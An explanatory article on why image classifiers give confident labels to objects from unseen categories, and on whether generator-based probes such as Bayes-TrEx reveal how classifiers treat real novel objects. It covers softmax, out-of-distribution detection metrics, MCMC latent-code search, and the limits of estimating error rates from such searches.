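# Do generated images of unseen categories show how a classifier will treat real novel objects?

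## Why do classifiers give confident answers about things they have never seen?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers make one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Suppose a driving system's classifier learned from pictures of pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and its camera picks up a tandem bicycle. Because "tandem" is not on its list, the classifier will return "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "car", and it may well do so with a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, use the tandem as an example of behaviour that developers should understand before a vehicle goes on the road.

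"Cyclist" would be a tolerable answer here, but "car" would be a bad one. With either label, the classifier's confidence matters a lot. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that a screening system may send doubtful cases to a reviewer and let confident ones through, so nobody checks a confident mistake.

The tandem belongs to an *unseen category*, a kind of object that was absent from both the training labels and the training images. Thick fog makes a picture of a cyclist unusual, but the correct label is still one of the classifier's options. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases because a classifier cannot give the correct label for a new category.

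### How scores become a confidence

A picture passes through the network's layers, and the last layer computes one score per label. A score is an ordinary number and can be negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

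*Confidence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the output assigns to a label, usually the top one. With invented scores, the tandem might come out like this:

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | |
| e^score | 2.72 | 54.60 | 1.65 | 58.97 |
| Probability | 0.046 | 0.926 | 0.028 | 1.000 |

Softmax divides by the total, so the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the picture shows, leaving nothing for "none of these". Subtracting 6 from every score gives −5, −2 and −5.5. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which have not changed, so "cyclist" still gets 0.926 even though all three scores are now negative. Chen and colleagues describe softmax confidence as a relative score for this reason. It shows which known label fits best, but not whether that label fits well.

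Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues, in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, trace the weakness of confidence thresholds to a 1990 paper on reading handwritten characters. Bendale and Boult gave an early full statement of the problem for deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). They blamed the closed label set and proposed replacing softmax with a method called OpenMax. For each label, OpenMax averages the score patterns of the training pictures that the network classified correctly, then fits a statistical curve to the largest distances between those pictures and their average. The curve converts a new picture's distance from the average into a probability that it is an outlier. OpenMax uses this probability to lower the scores of the leading labels and gives some probability to an extra label, "unknown", so the probabilities of the known labels no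 longer have to sum to 1.

OpenMax removes the requirement that the known classes' probabilities add up to one, but a harder problem remains. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unfamiliar species of shark may produce a pattern too similar to those of familiar sharks for their method to reject it.

Adding an "other" label during training has a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

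The sum rule explains why the classifier has to pick some label, but not why that label's probability is much higher than the others, since softmax can also return a third for each label.

### Measuring whether unfamiliar inputs stand out

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the process behind the training data would not produce it. An *OOD detector* flags such inputs by comparing a score to a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as the score and flags any input that falls below the threshold.

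Researchers often use two measures to evaluate detectors. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while FPR95 describes performance at one that an engineer might use.

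Both appear in an experiment by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained a network on handwritten digits, reached a test error of about 0.5%, and then fed it other material:

| Pictures | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (familiar) | 0.991 | – | – |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.374 |
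| Clothing | 0.654 | 0.972 | 0.121 |
| Grey photographs of animals and vehicles | 0.492 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| Random noise | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

Letters are by far the hardest case. The matching threshold accepts 37% of them as digits, even though the AUROC is 0.883. Larger classifiers are no safer. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and found that detectors of this general type had an average FPR95 above 60%.

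A better detection score can't solve this problem in general. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detection method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Good results on clothing are therefore a reason to trust a detector on clothing, but they don't show how well it will do on letters.

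### Where the margin comes from

The explanation most relevant to the tandem is *shared features*. A feature is a pattern that some unit inside the network responds to, such as a spoked wheel or a bent knee. Training reinforces only the features that help separate the labels on the list. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network trained to tell trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If some of the features that separate trucks from cars also match the dog, the network may label the dog a truck with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested a version of this with a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector that measured distance in feature space reached an AUROC of only 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing.

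If shared features are the cause, classifiers should be most confident about new objects that closely resemble a known category, and should mistake them for that category. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, tested the first prediction on a large scale. They trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species, so that the networks could not have learned about other species from earlier training, and then showed them unseen species at increasing distances on the tree of life. The AUROC was 0.68 for the closest relatives and generally rose with distance. They call the underlying problem the "familiarity trap".

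Better networks also give confident answers about unseen categories, and may do so more often. Chen and colleagues looked at pictures of unseen aircraft types that already had a confidence of at least 0.9, and counted how many of these a confidence threshold accepted as known. The share was 48% with features from an older network (ResNet-50) and 87% with features from a stronger one (DINOv2). The comparison is rough because the older system was a poor classifier, accepting and correctly naming only 10% of the known aircraft, against 50% for the newer one. Both shares also leave out every unseen aircraft below 0.9, so they are not error rates for all unseen aircraft. Still, the result doesn't suggest that stronger features alone will solve the problem.

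*DCAC* (2026) lists two further sources of false confidence. The first is a background that the new picture shares with a known category. For example, a classifier could label a tandem on a cycle path "cyclist" partly because of the path. Lang and colleagues may have seen this effect. Their bird networks rejected plants and fungi less reliably than non-bird animals, and they suggest this is because so many bird photographs have plants in the background. The second source affects models such as CLIP, which compare a picture with the text of each label. Some pictures lie unexpectedly close to the text of a label that they do not resemble at all.

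*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes how networks trained on ImageNet labelled microscope images and pictures of rangoli (a South Asian decorative art). These images have no close match among the labels, and the networks' answers spread over many unrelated ones. One would expect a classifier to label most tandems "cyclist" instead, because that label is a close match. The pattern of wrong labels is therefore a clue to the cause of the errors, although scattered labels can still come with high confidence.

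Dietterich and Guyer asked instead why confidence ever falls on a new object. Their *familiarity hypothesis*, as Lang and colleagues summarise it, holds that deep networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, if the tandem gets a lower score than an ordinary bicycle, it is because some of the usual bicycle features responded weakly or not at all, not because the network detected a second saddle.

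This hypothesis describes the same mechanism as shared features, but in reverse, and it makes additional predictions. A tandem in front of a parked car may not be recognized as new, because the car supplies a full set of familiar features. An ordinary cyclist half hidden behind a van may look new. A novel object that activates enough familiar features will get a confident label, however strange the rest of it is. The hypothesis matters for real objects because these are all everyday scenes.

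### Two results about inputs far from the training data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found, more reassuringly, that their networks' outputs often moved towards a constant prediction as inputs became less like the training data. This prediction was close to the best one possible without using the input. For a classifier, that is the proportion of each label in the training set.

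They propose a mechanism based on the size of the network's internal signals. Features of familiar pictures line up with the network's weights and pass through the later layers at full strength, while features of unfamiliar pictures line up less well and shrink from layer to layer. The output for an unfamiliar picture therefore depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these constants encode something close to the label mix. In the tandem example, halving all three scores lowers the confidence in "cyclist" from 0.926 to 0.716.

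Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight image and text datasets. They measured how much each test set differed from the training set by training a small separate model to tell the two apart. The more easily this model could separate them, the closer the tested network's outputs were to the constant guess.

The experiments used altered inputs whose labels still applied, such as noisy photographs and sketches of known objects, so they did not test new categories such as tandems. And the constant guess is cautious only if the training set was balanced. If 90% of the training pictures showed cars, a prediction that drifted all the way to the constant guess would be "car" with a confidence of about 0.9.

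The drift also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered to mislead the network, and say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur. The digit network in the table above fits the pattern well, since its confidence falls steadily from letters to noise. But when Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, its mean confidence was 0.825 on random noise and only 0.764 on photographs of other kinds of objects. Mundt and colleagues trained a standard classifier on pictures of clothing and found it overconfident on every unrelated dataset they tried. An uncertainty threshold that kept 95% of the clothing flagged 18% of house-number photographs and 51% of spoken digits converted into images. With the same type of network trained on handwritten digits, between 85% and 94% of the unrelated material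 was flagged. Distance from the training data seems to lower confidence in many cases, but the size of the effect varies a great deal with the training set.

Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem that seems to imply the reverse. It applies to ReLU networks, which are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Many image classifiers are of this type. Under a mild condition on the network, if almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the confidence in some label approaches 1.

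The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. As α grows, the point αx moves away from the origin and eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the score of label k equals α times a slope plus a constant. The label with the largest slope eventually has the highest score, and its lead keeps growing with α, so softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1. Doubling the tandem's three scores already raises the probability of "cyclist" from 0.926 to 0.997. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that networks whose units respond only near stored training examples give almost equal probabilities far from the data.

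The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues state that it therefore does not directly apply to images, whose pixels must lie between black and white. Even so, when they multiplied noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence and then clipped the results back into the permitted brightness range, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 0.95. However, these images were harsh noise patterns, unlike anything found on a road.

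The theorem and the drift are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues scale the input up without limit and the internal signals grow, whereas Kang and colleagues use inputs of normal size and the signals shrink. Neither result is much help in predicting how a classifier will treat a tandem in daylight, which has ordinary pixel values and looks a lot like a bicycle. For realistic objects, a better guide is which features of the known categories the object has and which it lacks.

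### Generated images as substitutes

A developer could photograph some tandems and test the classifier on them. Doing this for every object that might appear on a road is impractical, and some of those objects do not exist yet. This makes it appealing to use a *generator*, a model that turns random numbers or a text prompt into an image.

The older design, the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), trains two networks against each other. One produces images, the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. The first network's input is a *latent code*, a list of random numbers. Changing the code changes the picture, often smoothly, so a program can search for a code that produces a picture with a desired property. A *diffusion model* is instead trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and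 removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt.

Bayes-TrEx, a method by Booth and colleagues, searches latent codes for images of unseen categories that a classifier labels with high confidence. This kind of test is an *extrapolation probe*.

Researchers often judge a generator by its *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). They run a set of generated images and a set of real ones through a fixed network called Inception, summarise each set's features by their average and spread, and compute the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID means the two sets are more similar. The GANs that Booth and colleagues trained had an FID of 11.83 for handwritten digits and 29.44 for clothing, while variational autoencoders, another type of generator, had 72.33 and 87.89. FID describes whole sets, so a generator with a good FID can still produce a bad image of a tandem. It also relies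 on Inception's features, and the classifier under test may respond to different ones.

*Correlation* is the usual way to compare results on generated and real images. It measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. It doesn't measure whether the numbers in one list are higher overall than those in the other. Suppose three classifiers make confident errors on 10%, 20% and 30% of generated tandems, and on 1%, 2% and 3% of real ones. The correlation is 1, and the generated images rank the classifiers correctly, but they overstate the rate of confident errors tenfold.

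### Why the cause matters

A generated tandem is a good substitute for a real one only if the classifier responds to both for the same reason. If it calls the generated tandem a cyclist because of the wheels and the riders' posture, it should give a similar answer for a photograph with the same wheels and posture. But its confidence might come from an artefact that the generator leaves and a camera does not, in which case the developer has found a fault that no real tandem will trigger. Generated images can also hide a fault. If the classifier's confidence depends on the spokes and the generator blurs them, tests on generated images will understate how confidently it mislabels real tandems.

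A classifier can give an artificial image and a real unfamiliar one the same wrong label for very different reasons. In Bendale and Boult's examples, a network labels both an artificial picture and a photograph of rocks as "baseball", with a confidence of 1.0 for the picture, which was constructed to get that answer, and 0.15 for the photograph. This is only one example of each kind, and the artificial picture looks nothing like a real object, so a modern generator should do better.

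The other result comes from the digit network, whose mean confidence on ordinary noise was 0.463. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise picture for the highest confidence, the mean rose to 1.000. The search had found pictures that raise the network's confidence for reasons unrelated to digits. A probe also searches for high confidence. Its generator limits the search to plausible-looking pictures, which ought to help avoid this problem, but how much it helps needs to be measured.

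Agreement on one category may not carry over to the next, either. Li and colleagues selected the internal features that best separated one set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet images. A detector that used only those features did better on that set but worse on others, including textures and wildlife photographs. If different features distinguish different novel objects, a generator could reproduce the features that matter for tandems but miss those that matter for mobility scooters.

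Researchers can test whether a classifier's confident answer on a generated image predicts its answer on a photograph of the real object. They can give the same classifier a set of generated tandems and a set of photographs of real ones, then compare the labels and confidences.

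## How does a generator-based probe work, and what did the first one find?

Bayes-TrEx produces the generated images for such a comparison. Booth and colleagues presented it at the AAAI conference in 2021 as a general tool for inspecting classifiers, with the study of unseen categories as one of several uses. They objected that developers usually look for a classifier's confident mistakes in a labelled test set, which may contain very few. Zhao, Dua and Singh had already searched a GAN's latent space for mistakes in 2018, but they started from a given picture and looked for a similar one that the classifier would get wrong, while Bayes-TrEx searches the generator's whole range.

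A search without a generator can produce an image like the artificial "baseball" picture, which gets a high confidence score but looks like no real object. Booth and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread. Many possible pictures would score 0.5 for each label, but most of them are unrealistic. Bayes-TrEx searches for the ones that could plausibly appear among pictures of dogs and loaves.

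### From a target confidence to a picture

The developer first chooses a label and a target confidence, which is 1 for an extrapolation probe. Generating pictures at random and keeping only those that match the target exactly can't work, because softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. Even with a target of 0.9, so few pictures match exactly that a random search would almost never find one. Requiring an exact match also gives no indication of how close a picture is, since 0.89 and 0.1 both count as failures.

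Booth and colleagues solve this by widening the target. They treat each confidence as a reading with a small random error, drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, and then look for pictures that could have produced a reading of 1. A near miss now counts for something. Compared with a perfect score, its weight is e^(−(1 − confidence)² ÷ 2σ²), which works out as follows:

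| Confidence in the chosen label | Weight relative to a confidence of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.0003 |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000000000000000002 |

The tandem, with its invented confidence of 0.926, would keep about a third of the full weight. A smaller σ brings the results closer to the target but makes them harder to find, and a larger σ lets in more pictures the classifier is unsure about.

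The other obstacle is the number of pixels. A small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every such list looks like noise. Bayes-TrEx therefore searches latent codes instead of pixels. In the digit and clothing experiments, a code has only five numbers. If z is a code, g(z) is the picture that the generator makes from it, and f(g(z)) is the classifier's confidence in the chosen label for that picture. The search then follows this formula:

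p(z | u = 1) ∝ p(z) × p(u = 1 | z)

Here u is the blurred reading, a random number from a bell curve centred on f(g(z)) with standard deviation σ. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each code given that the reading was 1. On the right, p(z) is the *prior*, which describes how often the generator would use that code without a search. Booth and colleagues' GANs draw each number in the code from a standard bell curve, so codes made of small numbers are more common than codes with large ones. The last term is the weight in the table, up to a constant. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Getting true probabilities would require dividing by the total over all codes, but the search only compares codes with each other, so it doesn't need the total.

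The prior is meant to keep the search among typical pictures, but higher confidence can offset it. The squares of five standard bell-curve numbers add up to 5 on average, and the prior shrinks as e^(−sum of squares ÷ 2). If an average code, with a sum of 5, produces a picture that gets a confidence of 0.90, its weight is e^(−2.5) × e^(−2). A less typical code, with a sum of 9, has the same weight, e^(−4.5) × 1, if its picture gets a confidence of almost exactly 1. The search can therefore favor a somewhat unusual picture as much as an average one when the unusual picture gains the last tenth of confidence.

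At lower confidences the prior hardly matters. A picture at 0.50 confidence is behind a confident one by a factor of about 10²², far more than ordinary differences in typicality can make up. If the generator can produce confident mistakes at all, the formula puts nearly all the weight on them, however rare they are. This helps find errors but hides how common they are.

Booth and colleagues draw codes from the posterior using *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a family of methods that move through the space of codes and visit each region in proportion to its weight. In the simplest version, random-walk Metropolis, the program proposes a small random step from its current code. If the new code has a higher weight, the program moves there. If the weight is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old, and otherwise stays where it is. It records its position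 after each proposal. The generator then decodes the recorded codes into pictures for a person to inspect.

For digits and clothing, Booth and colleagues used a faster related method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the weight to make longer moves. It needs a smooth path from code to picture to confidence, which a GAN provides. They took 2,000 samples per search, which would take about 39 minutes for digits and 65 for clothing at their reported speeds on a single graphics card. Neighbouring samples in a chain can be close variants, so 2,000 samples may contain far fewer distinct pictures. No reliable general rule exists for deciding when such a search has run long enough. Booth and colleagues chose their stopping points based on rough performance checks and the amount of computing required.

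A side experiment suggests that the search works. Booth and colleagues had trouble finding sharp GAN digits that a classifier rated 50/50 between two labels, either because the search was failing or because hardly any such images existed. They then trained a classifier to be uncertain between each digit and the next one, and repeated the search with the same GAN. It succeeded for all ten pairs. They concluded that ordinary classifiers are rarely uncertain about sharp, realistic images. If this also holds for unseen categories, such as bags, a classifier's confident answers about them are less surprising.

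### How the probe guarantees a wrong answer

Booth and colleagues choose the generator so that a confident answer will be wrong, because the formula alone doesn't ensure this. If a GAN produces only T-shirts, trousers, coats, sneakers and bags, a classifier that answers "ankle boot" must be wrong, and nobody has to label the image to know it.

This shortcut assumes that the GAN stays within its categories. A GAN trained on the digit 4 could close the top of the 4 and produce an image that most people would read as a 9, which would make "9" a reasonable answer from the classifier. Booth and colleagues' numerical evaluation compares the classifier's confidence on the generated pictures with the target confidence. This tests whether the search worked, but not whether the pictures still belong to the intended category. The published FID scores don't help much either, because they are for GANs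 trained on all ten categories of each dataset, while the extrapolation probes used GANs trained only on the excluded categories.

### What the probe found

Booth and colleagues ran the probe on three collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Each has ten categories, and they trained a classifier on five and a GAN on the other five. The third collection, CLEVR, contains computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

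| | Categories the classifier knew | Unseen categories in the generated images | Confidence in one target label (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0, 1, 3, 6, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | "6": 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pullover, dress, sandal, shirt, ankle boot | T-shirt, trousers, coat, sneaker, bag | "sandal": 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| CLEVR | cube, sphere, cylinder | cone | "one cylinder": 0.96 ± 0.03 |

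These confidences are high because the search selected for them. They show that the search succeeded, but they are not typical of how the classifiers treat generated sneakers or cones.

The specific confusions are more informative. On MNIST, the probe found unseen digits that the classifier labelled 0, 1 or 9 with a confidence of about 0.99. Booth and colleagues say that few of these confusions looked reasonable, probably because digits differ so much in shape. On Fashion-MNIST, some confusions were predictable, such as sneakers labelled as sandals or ankle boots. But the classifier also confidently labelled various styles of bag as sandals, shirts and ankle boots, which a developer who had prepared only for sneakers would have missed.

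Another experiment by Booth and colleagues weakly supports the bag result. They trained GANs on every category except one, then searched for generated pictures that a classifier confidently assigned to the missing category. When that category was "bag", the search tended to find chunky shoes. So shoes and bags may share features in these small grey pictures, as the shared-features explanation predicts. But both results come from generated images, so a flaw common to the GANs could have caused both.

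CLEVR's pictures come from a graphics program instead of a GAN. The "code" is a description of the scene that lists objects with their positions and colours, and the search changes it step by step. The graphics program provides no slope to follow, so Booth and colleagues used the random walk, with 500 samples at 3.75 seconds each. They added a cone to the permitted objects, removed the cube, and looked for scenes that the classifier confidently described as containing cubes. One scene got a confidence of 0.985 for "one cube" and another 0.925 for "five cubes". Similar searches for cylinders and spheres also turned up cones. On a conference poster, they also show scenes with corgis that the classifier described as containing five cubes, with a confidence of about 0.90.

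The poster example is more troubling than the cones because corgis and cubes have little in common. However, this classifier was already weak. Booth and colleagues took it ready-made from CLEVR's creators and put its accuracy at only about 60%. It was also overconfident on familiar objects. In one scene with only cylinders and cubes, it gave a confidence of 0.971 that there was one sphere.

That scene also shows an advantage of rendered images, which is that a developer can delete an object and test the classifier again. A GAN picture of a bag has no list of parts from which to delete the handle. In the rendered scene, a *saliency map*, which shows the pixels that most influence an answer, highlighted a small red cylinder. When Booth and colleagues deleted the cylinder and rendered the scene again, the confidence in a sphere dropped to 0.001. This is much better evidence about the cause of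 the error than the saliency map alone. In another scene, deleting a cylinder that the classifier had apparently taken for a cube lowered the confidence from 0.935 to 0.290, so that cylinder was probably only part of the cause. For the cones, they report a saliency map that highlights the cones as the source of the "cube" answer.

The cones also avoid the concern about generator artefacts that photographs lack. CLEVR's training images were themselves rendered, so a rendered cone is as genuine as any other object in the dataset. The cone result is therefore probably the most secure of the three, but it comes from simple scenes of plain solids on an empty floor.

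### The real bags

Booth and colleagues needed real pictures of bags to build the GAN that generated the bag images. Fashion-MNIST has thousands, including 1,000 in its test set. The researchers don't report running the five-label classifier on those 1,000 pictures, which would take seconds and show how many it labels as ankle boots and with what confidence. They also don't report the same test for the excluded digits.

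Classifiers had already been tested on unfamiliar images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a digit classifier had a mean confidence of 86% on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Confidence still separated these characters from digits with an AUROC of 0.96, because the digits scored even higher. In 2019, Mundt and colleagues tested clothing classifiers on unrelated datasets. One version averaged 50 slightly different passes through the network to better estimate its uncertainty. These tests used real images from other collections, and images of bags withheld from training would have been an even simpler choice.

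Booth and colleagues were demonstrating a tool, and the excluded categories stood in for objects that a developer might meet later. But a developer with enough pictures of tandems to train a GAN on them could show the classifier those pictures directly. The probe would be most useful for an object with no pictures, but a GAN trained this way can't draw that object. The cones come closer to that situation, because someone only had to describe their shape to the graphics program.

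A generator might still help when real pictures exist. If the classifier labels one bag in 100,000 as an ankle boot, a test on 1,000 bags will almost certainly miss it, while a search through the GAN's range could find it. Results on CLEVR's familiar objects provide some evidence for this. Among 15,000 test scenes, Booth and colleagues found none in which the classifier was wrongly confident that there were two cylinders, but Bayes-TrEx generated several. The same kind of rendering produced both sets of images, so these are real mistakes that the test set missed.

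The argument has a gap for the bags, because some of the GAN's pictures may match no bag that anyone could photograph, even though a GAN can fill in styles between the bags it has learned from. The real bags could have helped here too. If the classifier had labelled hundreds of them "ankle boot" with high confidence, the probe would have been right but hardly necessary. If it had labelled none of them that way, the next step would be to check whether its confidence in "ankle boot" was at least unusually high for the real bags most like the generated ones. If it was, the generated pictures would look like rare cases of a real weakness; otherwise, one would suspect the GAN.

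No published follow-up seems to have filled this gap, though a test this small could be in an appendix and easy to miss. The same group applied the method to robot controllers instead. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) uses posterior sampling to find situations in which a controller behaves in a specified way, such as moving jerkily. It covers three kinds of controller on two tasks, navigating in two dimensions and reaching with a seven-jointed arm.

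### A confusion matrix from another classifier

Booth and colleagues do compare the bag result with real pictures, but the comparison is easy to misread. They use the test set's *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often pictures of each category receive each label. They report that it shows no bags labelled as ankle boots, whereas the probe found bags that were. They take this as further evidence that the probe reveals things that standard testing doesn't.

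The matrix very probably describes a different classifier from the one in the probe. The probe's classifier had five labels, and "trousers" wasn't among them, so it would misclassify every pair of trousers in the test set. But Booth and colleagues found only three pairs misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.85. This fits a classifier trained on all ten categories, which would have a label for bags.

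Adding a bag label changes how a classifier treats bags. It provides a correct option, which will usually get the highest score, and it changes which features training reinforces, since the network must now tell bags from boots. A bag-trained classifier's success at never mistaking a bag for a boot therefore doesn't show how a classifier that has never seen a bag and has no label for it would respond.

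If the matrix did come from the five-label classifier, however, then that classifier labeled none of 1,000 real bags as ankle boots, but labeled generated bags as ankle boots with near-total confidence. This would provide the otherwise missing comparison of real and generated bags on the same classifier, and it would cast doubt on the probe. Standard testing would indeed have missed the confusion, but perhaps only because real bags don't cause it.

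A test on the real bags would also need someone to look at the pictures, because some of the "bags" that a classifier calls shirts could be mislabeled shirts. Booth and colleagues inspected all 84 test digits that their classifier had confidently "misclassified" and judged that 60 were mislabeled in the dataset. They judged the same of 42 of the 93 clothing pictures they checked.

Another experiment in the paper allows a partial comparison between generated and real pictures, though of familiar digits in a new style. Booth and colleagues compared two classifiers that had learned digits from photographs of house numbers. One had also been adapted to handwritten digits using ADDA, a procedure that needs only unlabelled examples of them. The adapted classifier got 71% of real handwritten digits right, against 61% for the other. Booth and colleagues then searched a GAN for pictures on which each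 classifier was confident, and labelled 100 per classifier by hand. The adapted classifier was right on 72 of its pictures and the other on 80. The adapted classifier did worst on the label "1", where it was wrong on all ten pictures, many of which were plainly zeros.

They conclude that adaptation made the classifier overconfident. It may have, but a difference of eight pictures in a hundred could be due to chance, and the search drew ten pictures for every label regardless of how often the classifiers use it. They could have tested the conclusion directly on the real digits, which were available here too, by checking how often each classifier's high-confidence labels were correct.

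### When the search finds nothing

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that GANs and variational autoencoders produce less variety than the data they learn from and take a lot of computing power to train for high-resolution images. If the GAN never learned to generate a clutch bag, searching its codes can't show how the classifier would treat one. Booth and colleagues also leave it to future work to estimate how much of the relevant range of pictures a search has covered.

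Bayes-TrEx is also limited to small latent spaces, such as these five-number codes, because sampling from high-dimensional ones by MCMC is an open problem. Five numbers may describe the main variations in a tiny grey picture of a shoe, but they can't describe a street scene with its lighting, traffic and weather.

The narrow target makes the search harder in any number of dimensions. Suppose two different styles of bag both pass for ankle boots, and every path between them leads through pictures with a confidence of 0.5. Given the weights in the table above, a chain that starts in one style will almost never reach the other by small steps. All 2,000 pictures it returns will show one kind of mistake, and you couldn't tell from them that there is another. Booth and colleagues mention that σ could start large and shrink gradually, which would make such crossings easier early on, but they kept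 it at 0.05 throughout.

The Bayes-TrEx researchers warn that, as with ordinary software testing, a lack of bad examples doesn't mean a system is free of defects, and that designers and users who see none might come to trust it too much. MIT News' *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* is less careful. It says a doctor could use Bayes-TrEx to look for confident errors on X-rays and so "ensure" that a diagnosis system doesn't miss any variant of a disease, which no search of this kind can do. It also suggests that the tool could prepare a self-driving car for a Segway, which the car's software might mistake for something as large as a car or as small as a bump in the road. The experiments behind that suggestion used images of digits, clothes and coloured solids.

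An empty result can mean that the classifier is sound, that the generator can't draw the troublesome object, or that the search got stuck. The trick with the deliberately undecided classifier could help distinguish these explanations. A developer could train a copy of the classifier to label a certain style of bag as an ankle boot, and check whether the probe finds the planted fault. If the probe misses it, an empty result for the original classifier is very little evidence that the classifier is sound. If the probe finds it, the generator and the search can both reach that style of bag, but the developer has learned nothing about styles that the generator can't draw.

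## Does finding confident errors show how often they would happen?

Bayes-TrEx searched generated pictures of unseen clothing for images that the classifier would confidently label "ankle boot", and the mean confidence of those it found was 0.993. The same search of familiar clothing, including boots, gave 0.996. Like the probe's other averages, these mostly show that the search reached its target, so their closeness doesn't mean that the classifier generally scores bags and sneakers almost as highly as boots for that label.

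A low mean confidence isn't evidence of a cautious classifier either, since the search that found the confident two-cylinder errors had a mean of only 0.545 (standard deviation 0.230). The length of the search also matters. For scenes of cones labelled "five cubes", Booth and colleagues ran the search for 1,500 samples instead of the usual 500.

### One bag in a million

Suppose the classifier calls one generated bag in a million an ankle boot, with a confidence of 0.99, and gives each of the others a confidence of 0.5. Bayes-TrEx's formula gives the rare bag a weight of e^(−0.02), or about 0.98, and each of the others a weight of e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²².

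An ideal search returns each kind of bag in proportion to its frequency times its weight. This product is about 10⁻⁶ for the rare bag and about 2 × 10⁻²² for the ordinary ones, so the search would return one ordinary bag in about 5,000 trillion samples. A run of 2,000 would contain only "ankle boots".

Other starting assumptions give these results:

| Generated bags at 0.99 | Confidence of the rest | Search results at 0.99 | Mean confidence of results |
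|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.99 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.5 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.7 | 98% | 0.99 |
| 1 in a million | 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.80 |

In the first three rows, the error rate falls by a factor of 10¹⁹ while the mean changes by 0.01. The last row differs because a bag at 0.8 is a near miss, and near misses are a million times more common than the rare bag. So the mean can give some information, but only about how common near misses are.

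In principle, a developer can work backwards from the search results to the rate of confident errors. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, analyse a general version of this kind of search, which they use to find failures in vehicles and control systems. Their method multiplies the probability of each generated scenario by e^(βS), where S scores how failure-like the scenario is and β sets how strongly the search favours high scores. They prove that this raises the share of failures if failures tend to score higher than non-failures. The new share is an exact reweighting of the old one, so dividing each result by its weight undoes the search's effect on the share.

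For the bags, this means counting each result at 0.99 about once and each result at 0.5 about 5 × 10²¹ times. This gives the correct answer, one in a million, only if the sample contains ordinary bags at their expected rate of one in 5,000 trillion. A realistic run contains none, so the corrected estimate would be that the classifier calls every generated bag an ankle boot.

The other way to recover the error rate is from the total weight over all codes, which Bayes-TrEx doesn't need and never computes. Here the total is 0.00000098, nearly equal to the error rate. The simplest way to estimate the total is to draw codes at random.

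### Drawing at random

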